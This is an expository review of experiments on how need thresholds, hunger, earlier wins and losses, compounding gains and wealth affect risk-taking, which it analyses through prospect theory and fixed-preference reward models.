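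Suppose a player has 2 points and three days to forage, with a 40 per cent chance each day of finding 3 points. They starve if they find nothing on the first two days, which happens 36 per cent of the time. Otherwise they finish with 2, 5 or 8 points. Counting starvation as zero, they finish with about 2.5 points on average.

The same people also chose between casino wheels with exactly the same final payoffs and probabilities, but without any mention of food. Korn and Bach then compared three families of models. One used the mean, variance and skewness of the payoffs, one let people distort the probabilities, and one added the probability of starving (or, in the casino, of winning nothing). The third family did best overall, though it gave the best fit for only 11 of the 22 people. Within it, the simplest model did best:

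value = average payoff − k × probability of ending with nothing

Korn and Bach treat this as evidence for a biological principle over economic models. The formula above is also an expected-utility model, though a slightly odd one, in which each final total is worth its face value except zero, which is worth −k. It is a linear reward with constant weights too, provided the modeller chooses "ended with nothing" as a feature instead of variance.

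However, the constant k differed between the two versions. Most people gave more weight to starving in the foraging task than to winning nothing in the casino, although the payoffs were identical. No fixed function of the final points can explain that difference. The word "starvation" may have made zero seem worse. The difference could also have arisen because everyone played the casino version first, or because the wheels displayed the chance of winning nothing, while players who foraged for several days had to work out their chance of starving.

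People may also use a rule of thumb when making a sequence of decisions. *Heuristic and optimal policy computations in the human brain during sequential decision-making* describes a task in which players make five daily decisions and earn money only if they have energy left at the end. Each day they can forage, which has a displayed chance of gaining energy but otherwise loses some, or wait, which always loses a smaller amount. The odds depend on the day's weather, which is equally likely to be either of two types.

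Suppose a player loses 1 unit by waiting and gains or loses 2 by foraging. A player with 2 units and two days left has a 60 per cent chance of success today. Tomorrow the chance will be either 90 or 50 per cent. If they forage today and succeed, they can wait out the last day, so they survive 60 per cent of the time. If they wait today, they have to forage tomorrow, and they survive 70 per cent of the time on average. The player should therefore wait, but a player following the simple rule "forage when success is more likely than not" would forage today. An analyst who assumed that players plan perfectly would mistake this error for a taste for risk.

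The two earlier experiments suggest that people respond to a few useful quantities, such as the gap to the target or the chance of ruin, but they don't show that people solve the whole problem. Someone inferring preferences from choices can therefore mistake a fixed goal pursued with a crude rule for a goal that changes.

### The same gambles in rich and poor surroundings

In a game with a target, a fixed-preference model can explain almost any shift in risk-taking if its state includes the player's points and remaining turns. *Foraging in a non-foraging task* (Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues, 2024) used a task with no target score and nothing to survive. In two online experiments in Japan, with 244 and 282 people after exclusions, participants repeatedly chose between a sure 10 points and a gamble for between 15 and 65 points, with the odds shown on screen. Everyone received the same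 50 yen (about half a US dollar) whatever they scored.

Mochizuki and colleagues changed the mix of gambles on offer between blocks without announcing the change. The chance of winning ranged from 20 to 60 per cent in the poor environment, 40 to 60 per cent in the intermediate one and 40 to 80 per cent in the rich one. The analysis covers only the gambles that appeared in all three environments, so the gambles themselves cannot explain any difference in acceptance.

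| Order of environments | First block | Second block | Third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, rich | 66% | 57% | – |
| Rich, poor | 51% | 56% | – |
| Intermediate, poor, intermediate | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Intermediate, rich, intermediate | 60% | 53% | 54% |

The table shows how often each group accepted these gambles. In the opening block of the first experiment, people in the poor environment accepted 66 per cent of them, against 51 per cent for people in the rich one. In the middle block of the second experiment, the rates were 58 per cent for the poor environment and 53 per cent for the rich one.

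This is a harder test for a fixed-preference account because the gamble's payoffs and odds are the same in both environments and the choice doesn't affect the future. A person with a fixed utility function should choose the same way in both, unless the points they have already collected make them feel richer. Mochizuki and colleagues found that people did gamble slightly less as their points accumulated, but simulations that left out accumulated reward still reproduced the shifts. Simulations that left out two measures of the environment did not, and produced more gambling in the rich environment than in the poor one. One measure compared the gamble's odds with the average odds in the current block, and the other compared the current block with the one before.

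One of their models multiplies the gamble's average payoff by 1 and its variance by a negative weight, so the shift appears as a change in a reward weight. In the first experiment, the estimated weight on variance was −0.0159 in the poor environment and −0.0200 in the rich one. A 40 per cent chance of 45 points has an average payoff of 18 and a variance of 486. Its value under the model is 10.3 points in the poor environment and 8.3 in the rich one, so it beats the sure 10 points only in the poor environment. In the second experiment, the weights were closer together, at −0.0182 and −0.0194.

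The effect of the current environment seems fairly solid. When Mochizuki and colleagues tested it by resampling participants, the difference was clear in the first experiment and reached p = 0.026 in the second. The effect of the previous environment is less certain. In the first experiment, they had to compare one group's opening block with the other group's closing block, so boredom or practice could contribute. The second experiment avoids this problem, but directly comparing the groups' last blocks gave p = 0.125. The groups differed clearly only in their change from the first block to the last (p = 0.006), and they had already differed a little in the first block, before either had seen a rich or poor environment.

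Mochizuki and colleagues argue that people treat money as animals treat food and take risks as if to maximise their chance of survival. I think the results better support a simpler idea they also discuss, that a 50 per cent chance looks attractive among worse offers and unattractive among better ones. They could not measure any private need that participants might have felt, and the change appears in different parameters depending on the model, including the curvature of utility, the weighting of probabilities and a general readiness to accept. A modeller could add "quality of recent offers" to the state and hold the weights fixed again. But that would no longer be an account of resources, and the modeller would have to explain why recent offers should matter to someone who can see all their options on the screen.

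The flat payment is also a limitation. Mochizuki and colleagues told participants to maximise their points, but bad choices did not reduce their pay, so participants may have shown habits they would correct if the points were worth money.

### Need when the outcomes are losses

Wyszynski and Diederich (2022), in *Keep your budget together!*, reversed the target game. Instead of collecting points, 44 students in Bremen started each block with 5,600 and tried not to lose too many. On each trial, they stood to lose between about 20 and 80 points. They could keep a fixed part of that amount or gamble on keeping all of it or none, with the same average result. Some blocks required them to finish with at least 2,800 points, others required at least 3,600, and the rest had no minimum. Students who fell short of the minimum received no pay for that block.

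A student who cared only about being paid should gamble when the minimum is 3,600 points and has little reason to when it is 2,800. Over the 96 ordinary trials in a block, a student who always took the sure option would lose 2,400 points and finish with about 3,200, roughly 400 above the lower minimum and 400 below the higher one. A student who always gambled would finish with the same total on average, with a standard deviation of about 255, and would reach 3,600 roughly one time in twenty.

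Wyszynski and Diederich expected people to gamble more as the minimum rose. They report that need, the odds and the wording all influenced risky choices. Half the trials described the sure option as points to "keep" and half as points to "lose", although the outcomes were the same. As with Korn and Bach's two versions, a model based only on outcomes can't reproduce the effect of wording.

They also looked for changes within a block. Stephens's theory suggests that an animal still short of food should take more risk when it has few chances left. Wyszynski and Diederich proposed that people instead gamble less as the amount they still need to hold the minimum falls. They found no sequential effect. I would give this result little weight, because the students had only one or three seconds for each choice and weren't shown the trial number. They had to count or guess how much of a block of 104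 trials was left, whereas Kolling's participants had only eight choices to track.

The earlier studies that Wyszynski and Diederich review mostly suggest that people take more risk when they are short of what they need. In an experiment by Diederich and colleagues, people who had to collect a minimum number of points gambled more when that minimum was higher. In another experiment, people with a large imaginary debt chose riskier investments when the safe ones could not clear it. Studies of managers in the early 1980s also found more risk-taking when returns fell below target, except that managers became less risk-seeking or even cautious if a loss could bankrupt the firm. A second threshold below the target would explain this exception without any change in what the managers wanted, much as an animal may avoid risk early in the day so that it does not starve before dusk.

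### Hunger and thirst

An experimenter can also change a person's actual needs, at least mildly. In *State Dependent Valuation*, Levy, Thavikulwat and Glimcher (2013) tested 55 people twice, once after lunch and once after four hours without food or drink. In each session they made 750 choices. Some were between a small, sure amount of money, water or a snack (sweets or crackers) and a lottery for more of the same reward. Afterwards everyone stayed in the laboratory for two hours with only the food and water they had won.

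On average, people chose the lottery 49 per cent of the time when hungry and thirsty and 45 per cent when full. Levy and colleagues also fitted a utility function of the form x^α, where a lower α means more risk aversion. For money, α rose from 0.59 when people were full to 0.65 when they were hungry. That raises the certainty equivalent of an even chance of $10 from about $3.09 to $3.44. The shifts for food and water were similar in size, and the evidence was weakest for money.

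The money result is the most interesting for models that assume fixed preferences. A hungry person may gamble for crackers because a few won't be enough. But participants couldn't leave to buy food, so winning $50 would not have fed them any sooner than winning $2. If the shift for money is real, it is hard to explain as a sensible response to a shortage of food.

Hunger also changed how people traded money for food. When the choice was between a sure 50 cents and a chance of food, 4 per cent of people took the food lottery every time when full, compared with 14 per cent when hungry. The model's estimate of the value of food relative to money rose by about a third. This change in the trade-off rate is separate from any change in risk attitude. A model with one fixed weight for crackers would miss it. The person's underlying values need not have changed, because someone who always values being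 fed the same amount can get more from a cracker when hungry.

In the study by Levy and colleagues, cautious people took more risk when hungry and bold people took less. The line fitted across people and rewards predicts that someone who picks the lottery 20 per cent of the time when full will pick it about 36 per cent of the time when hungry, while someone who picks it 80 per cent of the time when full will drop to about 67 per cent. Average risk-taking rose with hunger because most people were cautious when full.

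Some of this convergence would happen even if hunger had no effect, because a person with an extreme score in one session tends to have a less extreme one in the next. Levy and colleagues answer that this regression to the mean would leave the spread between people unchanged, whereas the spread was smaller when people were hungry. That is a good argument, but the spread fell by only about a fifth. A fall of that size would shrink a gap of 60 percentage points between two people to about 47, while the fitted line shrinks it to 31, so part of the apparent convergence is probably noise. Their very small p-value for the difference in spread is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they ran the test on 1,000 resampled values rather than on the 55 people.

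Deprivation made mice avoid risk, the opposite of what the budget rule predicts. Leblond, Fan and colleagues (2011), in *Motivational State and Reward Content Determine Choice Behavior under Risk in Mice*, offered mice two levers with the same average payoff in sugar water. One always gave a small drop, and the other, at the highest level of risk, gave a drop eight times as large on one press in eight. Mice with free access to food and water used both levers equally, but mice deprived of food or water preferred the safe lever. This preference was strongest at the start of a session and disappeared after about 40 minutes, as the mice filled up. Adding alcohol to the sugar water weakened the preference.

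Leblond and colleagues say that their results falsify the budget rule, if deprivation counts as a negative energy budget. But a hungry mouse doesn't necessarily expect to fall short. If a steady supply of small drops is enough to get it through the day, the rule predicts that it will take them. The risky lever also made mice wait, since it took eight trials on average to produce a drop and trials were at least ten seconds apart. A hungry mouse might choose the safe lever to get food sooner, regardless of its attitude to variability.

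De Agrò and colleagues found strong risk aversion in ants from colonies that had gone four days without food. Of 64 ants, 58 chose a steady sugar solution over one that alternated between weak and strong but had the same average concentration. Most still chose the steady solution when the variable one was better on average. The preference disappeared when the geometric mean of the weak and strong solutions (the square root of their product) equalled the steady one, as they had predicted from the idea that animals perceive sweetness on a roughly logarithmic scale. They didn't compare hungry ants with fed ones, so the experiment can't show how hunger affects this preference, but it does show how an animal can avoid variable food without taking its reserves into account.

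### Stealing below a threshold

In the experiments described so far, each person's choice affected only their own payoff. *Desperation and inequality increase stealing* (Radkani, Holton and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people who fall below a threshold also become more willing to take from others. Its four studies included 1,000 adults in Britain and the United States. Participants played online in groups of eight, and in each round they could cooperate for a small gain, work alone for nothing, or try to steal. Stealing either brought a larger gain or led to a still larger punishment, so it lost points on average. In most conditions, players lost part of their final payment for every round they spent below a threshold number of points.

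The table gives the odds of stealing when a player was below that number, divided by the odds when the player was above it. The last column gives the same ratio for players who faced no penalty for being below it.

| Study | People | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 2.63 | – |
| 2 | 160 | 3.77 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 183 | 3.33 | 1.01 |
| 4 | 573 | 2.75 | 1.32 |

The comparison without a penalty is needed because players can fall below the line by losing points, and losses or a wish to retaliate could increase stealing on their own. In study 3, being below 200 points more than tripled the odds of stealing when the penalty applied and made no difference when it didn't. The evidence for this contrast was weak in studies 2 and 4. In study 2, the contrast came at least as much from less stealing above the line as from more stealing below it.

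Radkani and colleagues' results did not support the theory they started from, which holds that desperate people steal because they have little left to lose, and so ignore how severe the punishment is. In study 3, doubling the punishment seemed to reduce stealing a little, though the estimate was too imprecise to be sure. The penalty for being below the line made no clear difference to this effect.

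Stealing also wasn't usually the best way to get back above the line. Suppose a player in study 3 has 190 points, where each point is worth 1 cent and each round below 200 costs 20 cents. Cooperation, if it works, adds 5 points a round, so the player spends one round at 195 before reaching 200. Theft gains 10 points half the time and, with the milder punishment, loses 15 the other half. A failed theft leaves the player at 175, and they spend five rounds below the line before cooperation brings them back. Theft therefore leads to 2.5 penalised rounds on average, compared with one for cooperation.

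In the last round, stealing would leave the player with an average of 177.5 cents, slightly more than the 175 from cooperating. But players didn't know which round would be the last. Those who stole earlier may have expected others to steal from them, which would make cooperation slower. They may also have valued getting above the line at once more than the penalty justified, which would be the kind of change in preference that constant weights rule out.

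Theft is a gamble that also harms someone else, so the increase in theft depends on how players trade off their own gain against cooperation, as well as on their taste for variance. A player may care as much about others below the line as above it, and still steal because 10 points are now worth more to them. If a linear model with weights on own points and on harm to others were fitted to these choices, the weights would make the player look more selfish. An experimenter could test whether the player cared less about others or had only become more willing to gamble by offering a gamble with the same payoffs as theft but no victim.

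The effects on the group were less consistent. In the first two studies, more theft was followed by lower trust. In study 4, Radkani and colleagues gave players in some groups unequal starting points, so that half of them began below the line. This had no clear effect on stealing over the whole game, because many of the poorer players soon caught up. Players in the unequal groups stole more in the first four rounds, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and trust was no lower.

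### What an imposed threshold can show

Experimenters who set a threshold can also remove it. Radkani and colleagues did this when they compared players who had the same number of points, with and without the penalty. Because the researchers assigned the penalty, the difference in study 3 is good evidence that the threshold itself caused people to take more risk. Surveys of poor and rich people can't easily provide such evidence, since the two groups differ in many other ways.

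But the experimenter also supplies the reason for caring about the threshold. Taking more risks to reach a target that determines their pay shows that people understand the rules and want the money, but not whether they have similar thresholds outside the experiment or where those thresholds would be. Someone who gambles to save a block of points may cover a rent payment by cutting back on food or asking a relative for help, options the game doesn't offer.

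The stakes are small too. In study 3 of the stealing game, players could earn up to $2.90 on top of a guaranteed $4, so even the most "desperate" participant left with $4. Radkani and colleagues point out that changing people's real material situation for research would be neither feasible nor ethical. Small stakes could make people bolder than they would be in real life, because ruin costs only a few dollars. They could also make people less desperate, because nothing important depends on getting back above the line. I don't know which effect is larger, and we can't find out from these experiments.

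The two human experiments that imposed no threshold come closer to measuring people's own preferences. Mochizuki's participants and Levy's hungry participants changed their choices without a target to justify the change, which is hard to explain with fixed weights. But the shifts were mostly modest, and neither experiment identifies what changed to produce them. A stronger test would be a target game that also offered gambles for cash that didn't count toward the target.

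## How do earlier outcomes and compounding gains change the next gamble?

Someone who has fallen behind in a target game may have good reason to gamble. But wins and losses also affect people's next gamble when they have no target to reach. The best-known account of this is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992.

### Prospect theory

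In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by its distance from a reference point R, the level from which they count gains and losses. R is usually what they have now, but it can also be what they expected to have. Post, van den Assem and colleagues (2008), in *Deal or No Deal?*, write the value of an outcome x as

v(x) = (x − R)^α if x is above R

v(x) = −λ·(R − x)^α if x is below R

When α is below 1, each extra euro gained adds less value than the one before, and each extra euro lost hurts less. The person is therefore risk-averse when choosing between gains and risk-seeking when choosing between losses. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated α at 0.88 and λ, which measures loss aversion, at 2.25, so a loss hurts 2.25 times as much as an equal gain pleases.

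The theory also replaces each probability p with a decision weight. Tversky and Kahneman used

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

with γ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. A one-in-seven chance then counts as 0.22 for a gain and 0.21 for a loss, while an even chance counts as only 0.42 and 0.45. If both outcomes are gains, w(p) applies to the better one and the other gets the remaining weight. If both are losses, w(p) applies to the worse one.

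Post and colleagues evaluate a gamble with an even chance of €25,000 or €75,000 at three reference points. The table gives their certainty equivalents and adds a column that includes the decision weights.

| Reference point | How the person sees the gamble | Certainty equivalent, true probabilities | Certainty equivalent, decision weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| €50,000 | Lose €25,000 or gain €25,000 | €44,169 | about €44,400 |
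| €75,000 | Lose €50,000 or break even | €52,255 | about €54,600 |
| €25,000 | Break even or gain €50,000 | €47,745 | about €43,700 |

A person offered a sure €50,000 would refuse it if their reference point were €75,000, but accept it at either of the other two reference points. Every row uses the same parameters, so risk-taking can reverse even when the parameters don't change.

A person's reference point may still be high after a large loss or low after a win. With true probabilities, both the recent loser and the recent winner are bolder than someone with the middle reference point. With decision weights, the loser is even bolder but the winner is slightly more cautious than the person in the middle, so the prediction for losers is more robust.

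### After a win or a loss

Richard Thaler and Eric Johnson tested in 1990 how earlier outcomes affect risk taking. As *Effects of surrounding positive and negative experiences on risk taking* recounts, they found that people accepted more risk after a gain, which they called the house-money effect. After a loss, people usually accepted less risk, unless the gamble offered a chance to win back what they had lost, an exception known as the break-even effect.

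A high reference point alone can't explain the caution after losses. Suppose someone has lost $30, still measures outcomes from where they started, and can now toss a coin to win or lose $9. Declining leaves them at −$30, and tossing leaves them at −$21 or −$39. The value curve implies risk-seeking throughout this range, so it predicts that they will toss, even though they can't break even.

Thaler and Johnson proposed that people count a new win separately from earlier winnings but subtract a new loss from those winnings. Suppose someone who is $100 up can bet $50 on a fair coin toss. With α at 0.88, and ignoring decision weights, the $100 has a subjective value of 57.5. Winning adds a separate $50, valued at 31.3, for a total of 88.8, while losing leaves $50, valued at 31.3. The average is 60.0, which is more than 57.5, so the person takes the bet. If they judged only the final totals of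 $150 and $50, the average would be 56.7 and they would refuse. They would also refuse if they ignored the earlier win and treated the toss as a fresh gamble.

Later studies also found the house-money effect. *Why are gainers more risk seeking* (Peng, Miao and Xiao, 2013) reproduced it in a series of studies with 915 students. In *How Do Prior Gains and Losses Affect Subsequent Risk Taking?*, racecourse bettors also took more risk after gains and less after losses. They liked to break even too, but did not necessarily make riskier bets to do so.

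### Deal or No Deal

Laboratory stakes are usually small, but Post and colleagues studied 151 contestants on the Dutch, German and American editions of a television show with a top prize of up to €5 million. A contestant owns one of 26 closed briefcases, each containing a different prize, and opens the others over up to nine rounds to learn which prizes are not in their own. After each round, a "banker" offers a sure sum for the contestant's briefcase. The offers start well below the average remaining prize and approach it in later rounds.

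A Dutch contestant named Frank opened the case containing the last large prize in round seven, and his average remaining prize fell from €102,006 to €2,508. He refused offers of €2,400 and then €3,500. In the last round he refused a sure €6,000 for an even chance of €10,000 or €10, and left with €10. If his reference point was €10,000, Tversky and Kahneman's α of 0.88 gives this gamble a certainty equivalent of about €5,460 with true probabilities, which predicts that he would take the €6,000. The stronger curvature that Post and colleagues estimated for Dutch contestants, an α of 0.52, raises the certainty equivalent to about €7,390, which is consistent with his refusal.

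Post and colleagues classed roughly the unluckiest third of contestants in each round as losers and the luckiest third as winners. The table shows how often each group accepted the banker's offer from round two onwards. The last row comes from a classroom version with real but much smaller prizes.

| Players | Average prize at the start | Losers | Neutral | Winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands (51) | about €400,000 | 14% | 31% | 25% |
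| Germany (47) | about €25,000 | 3% | 17% | 13% |
| United States (53) | about €100,000 | 8% | 18% | 14% |
| Students (40) | about €40 | 3% | 21% | 19% |

Losers kept playing even though the banker offered them a larger share of their average remaining prize. The evidence that winners also take more risk is thinner. Dutch winners accepted about 18 of 72 offers and neutral contestants about 22 of 70, a difference that could easily be chance. Post and colleagues also fitted a separate utility function to each group and report that winners were less risk-averse than neutral contestants in every edition. But their American estimates mostly show the opposite. For an even chance of €100,000 or nothing, the certainty equivalent is 86 per cent of the average payoff for neutral contestants and 65 per cent for winners. For losers it is above 100 per cent in all three countries.

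Bad luck in this game also shrinks the stakes, so losers might gamble simply because they have less money at risk. Post and colleagues tested this by running the classroom game again with 40 new students and prizes ten times larger. Students stopped in round 6.9 on average in both versions. Under a utility function fitted to the smaller game, an even chance of €1,000 or nothing is worth 7 per cent of its average payoff, while under one fitted to the larger game it is worth 59 per cent. The prospect theory parameters changed much less between the two games, with α at 0.73 and 0.70 and λ at 2.3 and 2.7. This is good evidence that people judge amounts relative to what they expected to win.

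The parameters were less stable on television, where λ was 2.4 for the Dutch and 4.5 for the Germans and Americans. Post and colleagues' version of prospect theory predicted 85 to 91 per cent of decisions, and expected utility predicted 76 to 89 per cent, but prospect theory had six free parameters instead of four. Three of the six describe how the reference point moves, since nobody can observe it directly. Other researchers have reached different conclusions from other editions. For example, Post and colleagues report that Andersen and colleagues found no loss aversion in the British edition.

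### Paper losses and realised losses

In some experiments people take more risk after a loss, and in others they take less. *The Realization Effect* (Imas, 2016) explains the difference by whether the loss has been realised. People took less risk after a realised loss, such as money they had handed over, and more after a loss of the same size that was still only on paper.

Prospect theory can produce this difference if settling a loss moves the reference point to the person's current wealth. Suppose someone has lost $30 and can make one of two fair bets. The long shot wins $30 one time in seven and otherwise loses $5. The reverse bet wins $5 six times in seven and otherwise loses $30. The table gives the value of each choice, calculated with the 1992 parameters and decision weights.

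| | Decline | Long shot | Reverse bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss still on paper | −44.9 | −37.3 | −47.6 |
| Loss settled | 0 | −2.3 | −6.7 |

The person takes the long shot only while the loss is unrealised, because winning would then cancel it. They refuse the reverse bet whether or not the loss has been realised, because the decision weights exaggerate the small chance of losing another $30. The realisation effect should therefore depend on whether the bet has a small chance of a large gain or a small chance of a large loss.

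Later experiments fit this fairly well. Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber repeated Imas's experiment and found more risk-taking while outcomes remained on paper, after gains as well as losses. They found no such effect for bets without positive skew, which lack the long shot's small chance of a large win. In Nielsen's *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes* (2019), people tended to choose bets with the reverse shape. They took more risk after gains and less after losses, and whether those outcomes were realised made little difference.

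Settling a loss doesn't change a person's wealth, so a model of choice can't capture its effect just by adding a running total to the state. The state also has to record which losses the person still regards as open.

### Why lifetime wealth can't explain small gambles

A fixed utility function of total wealth cannot explain all this when the sums are small, even though a person who has lost money is poorer. Matthew Rabin showed why in 2000. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) gives his best-known example. Suppose a risk-averse person who maximises expected utility would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11 at any level of wealth. That person must also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any amount, including a billion dollars.

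If a person refuses the small bet, the next $11 is worth no more to them than the last $10, so a dollar in the higher range is worth, on average, at most 10/11 as much as a dollar in the lower range. If they refuse at every level of wealth, the value of an extra dollar falls to at most 10/11 of its previous level with every $21 gained. After 100 such steps, when the person is only $2,100 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than one ten-thousandth of what it was worth at the start.

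For example, a person with the exponential utility function −exp(−x/110) only just refuses the small bet, but refuses any bet with an even chance of losing more than about $76, however large the prize. Logarithmic utility avoids this absurd result, but a person with it refuses the small bet only if their total wealth is below $110.

The same argument applies to changes in risk-taking during an experiment. If a participant has logarithmic utility and $100,000, winning $50 lowers their absolute risk aversion by 0.05 per cent. No plausible curvature over lifetime wealth would make a $50 win visibly change their behaviour. A need threshold could produce a visible change, because utility could then change sharply over a few dollars, but only for people who were near the threshold.

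One reply is that expected utility theory doesn't say what people must count as wealth. They may evaluate each gamble narrowly, as a change in income, and leave out their savings and future earnings. Post and colleagues estimated that Dutch contestants counted about €75,000 of wealth, far below a plausible lifetime figure. The estimate for students in the smaller game was €11, though it was very imprecise.

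Defining utility over income removes the absurd prediction but gives up the original claim that only final wealth matters. Bleichrodt and colleagues argue that "utility of income" is reference dependence under another name. Someone with $1,000 who wins $100 has the same final wealth as someone who started with $1,100, yet a utility of income treats them differently.

Probability weighting could also explain why people refuse small favorable bets. With linear utility, a person refuses an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 if the chance of winning carries a weight below 10/21, or 0.476, and typical estimates are lower than that. *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that arguments like Rabin's also apply to general alternatives to expected utility. Bleichrodt and colleagues test loss aversion against probability weighting by adding the same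 sum to every outcome, so that the small bet no longer involves a loss. This should remove the effect of loss aversion but not that of probability weighting. They conclude from their experiments that reference dependence explains the refusals and that probability weighting plays no part.

### When gains compound

Gambles also differ in how their results combine. Suppose a coin toss adds 50 per cent to a person's wealth on heads and removes 40 per cent on tails. One toss raises wealth by 5 per cent on average. But one head and one tail multiply it by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so over a long run wealth shrinks by about 5 per cent per toss. After ten tosses, 1,000 kroner has become 1,629 on average because a few very lucky sequences raise the average. The median result is 590, and the person is ahead only 38 per cent of the time.

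*Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) bases a theory of choice on whether wins and losses add up or multiply. When they add up, wealth grows fastest over time with the option that has the highest average change in wealth. When they multiply, it grows fastest with the option that has the highest average change in the logarithm of wealth. A person who always wants the fastest growth should therefore act as if their utility were linear when wins and losses add up and logarithmic when they multiply.

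Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2019), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested the same people with additive and multiplicative changes to their money. Twenty people came to a Copenhagen laboratory on two days, and 18 provided usable data. They started each day with 1,000 kroner (about $155) and watched nine images change their balance to learn what each image did. On one day the images added or subtracted up to 428 kroner, and on the other they multiplied the balance by factors from about a half to about two. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of images, knowing that each image in the chosen pair had an even chance of taking effect. They didn't see the results, and at the end of the day the computer applied ten of them, chosen at random, to their balance.

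Meder and colleagues fitted a utility function with constant relative risk aversion, η, which is 0 for linear utility and 1 for logarithmic utility. The most likely value of η was 0.15 on the additive day and 1.15 on the multiplicative day. It rose for all 18 people, by an average of 1.00 (95 per cent interval 0.83 to 1.17).

On the 25 choices where linear and logarithmic utility favoured different options, people chose the logarithmic option 72 per cent of the time on the multiplicative day, as the theory predicts. On the additive day they chose it 49 per cent of the time, although someone with linear utility would usually have chosen the other option.

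Meder and colleagues interpret the shift as a stable preference for growing wealth over time. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* supports that strategy for very long runs of gambles, but only ten outcomes affected each day's pay. A participant who wanted the highest average pay should have acted as if their utility were linear on both days. The shift is evidence that people don't simply maximise their average pay, but it doesn't show that they calculate growth rates.

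The spacing of the values assigned to the images suggests a simpler explanation. The nine additive amounts were equally spaced, and the nine multipliers were equally spaced on a logarithmic scale. A participant who learned only the order of the images, from worst to best, and chose the pair with the higher average rank would appear to have linear utility on the additive day and logarithmic utility on the multiplicative day, without thinking about growth. Using unequally spaced values would separate the two explanations.

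Meder and colleagues acknowledge other problems with their experiment. Participants couldn't finish in debt, which may have made them bolder on the additive day. The protection mattered less on the multiplicative day, because multiplying by a positive number never takes a balance below zero. Participants also had different experiences while learning the images, since the experimenters discarded sequences that went below zero or above 5,000 kroner. Because the study had 18 participants, Meder and colleagues make no claim about people in general. The one partial replication they cite tested how well people could tell the images apart, and found no strong evidence of a difference between the two conditions.

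*Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) examines whether an experiment of reasonable length can identify someone who maximises growth. Its simulated agents choose repeatedly between a safe option and a gamble, under dynamics that range from additive to multiplicative. The growth-maximiser is more likely to finish richest the longer the experiment runs, but luck can put another agent ahead in a short one.

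### What a fixed preference can absorb

A fixed preference can explain the break-even effect if the state includes a reference point that adjusts slowly after a loss. It can also explain the realisation effect if settling a loss resets that point, and it can explain aversion to small gambles if people measure gains and losses from their current position. The house-money effect is harder to explain because the explanation also seems to require Thaler and Johnson's bookkeeping rule. "Growth per round" could be a single feature with a constant weight across the additive and multiplicative days, provided the state includes whether gains add or multiply. A fixed utility function of the balance alone would predict the same η on both days.

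These explanations are useful only if the researcher can determine the extra part of the state in advance. Meder and colleagues could do this because they chose the dynamics. Reference points are harder to fix beforehand. If an analyst can choose one after seeing each decision, a fixed set of parameters can account for both caution and boldness, which makes the claim that preferences are constant very difficult to refute. The classroom games provide a better test, since an analyst could estimate the parameters in the €40 version and use them unchanged to predict choices in the €400 version. An experimenter could go further by telling randomly chosen players to expect a large prize and the rest a small one, then offering everyone the same final gamble.

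## Does wealth or poverty change risk-taking outside the laboratory?

An experimenter can give two players different balances, but outside the laboratory, people's wealth depends partly on risks they took earlier. Someone who enjoys risk may start a business and end up rich, or bankrupt. A difference in risk-taking between rich and poor people therefore doesn't show that money changed anyone's attitude. To test whether it did, researchers have to follow the same people as their wealth rises and falls.

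### Comparing richer and poorer people

Comparisons between people have linked poverty to both less and more risk-taking. *Poverty is associated with both risk avoidance and risk taking* (De Courson, Frankenhuis and Nettle, 2025) reviews these comparisons before reporting a new survey. In high-income countries, most studies find that people with less money take fewer risks in gambling tasks. In low-income countries, some studies find the same, others find no relation, and a few find the reverse. The poorest farmers in an Indian study were extremely willing to take risks. Among poor farmers in Madagascar, food insecurity was the best positive predictor of risk-taking in hypothetical gambles. In three of four groups of herders, the poorest households kept mostly small livestock, which are more productive than camels but cope less well with drought.

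A poor household may avoid risk because it couldn't absorb a loss, or take risks because it has little left to lose. A straight line fitted to data from rich and poor households can show only one of these effects. Barsky and colleagues divided older Americans into fifths by income and by wealth and found that the poorest and richest fifths were the most willing to take risks, a pattern that a straight line would have hidden.

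These patterns could all occur without any change in anyone's attitude to risk. *Wealth Fluctuations and Risk Preferences* (2023) raises the same difficulty for investors, who differ in ways that researchers can't observe. Researchers have to estimate the effect of wealth from changes within individuals over time, and few datasets record those changes well.

### Following the same people

The Health and Retirement Study is a long-running survey of older Americans. Its interviewers asked people to choose between a job that guarantees their current family income for life and a job with an even chance of doubling that income or cutting it by a third. They then asked those who chose the risky job about a larger possible cut, and those who refused it about a smaller one. Sahm (2007), in *Stability of Risk Preference*, analysed 18,625 sets of answers that 12,003 people gave between 1992 and 2002.

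The answers place each person's relative risk tolerance, the reciprocal of relative risk aversion, within a range. For example, someone who accepts a possible cut of a fifth but refuses one of a third has a tolerance between 0.27 and 0.50. Sahm then separates the two questions with the model

log θ(i,t) = β·x(i,t) + a(i), with a(i) = λ·x̄(i) + u(i)

where θ(i,t) is person i's risk tolerance at time t, x(i,t) is their circumstances at that time, and x̄(i) is the average of those circumstances over the whole survey. The coefficient β measures what happens to a person when their circumstances change. λ measures how people who tend to be in those circumstances differed from others all along, and u(i) is whatever else is lasting about the person.

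For income, β is 0.03 (standard error 0.03), so doubling someone's income relative to their own average would raise their risk tolerance by about 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −2 to +6 per cent. Changes in wealth also had no measurable effect. People whose average income was 10 per cent higher than others' were 0.9 per cent more tolerant of risk, perhaps because risk-tolerant people choose riskier work that pays better.

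Comparing people who have lost a job with people who haven't can be misleading about how job loss affects risk tolerance. People who lost a job later in the survey were already 19 per cent more tolerant of risk than people who never did. After the job loss, their tolerance fell by about 6 per cent, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Someone who interviewed people only after the layoffs would find the displaced workers about 13 per cent more tolerant of risk and might conclude that losing a job makes people take risks.

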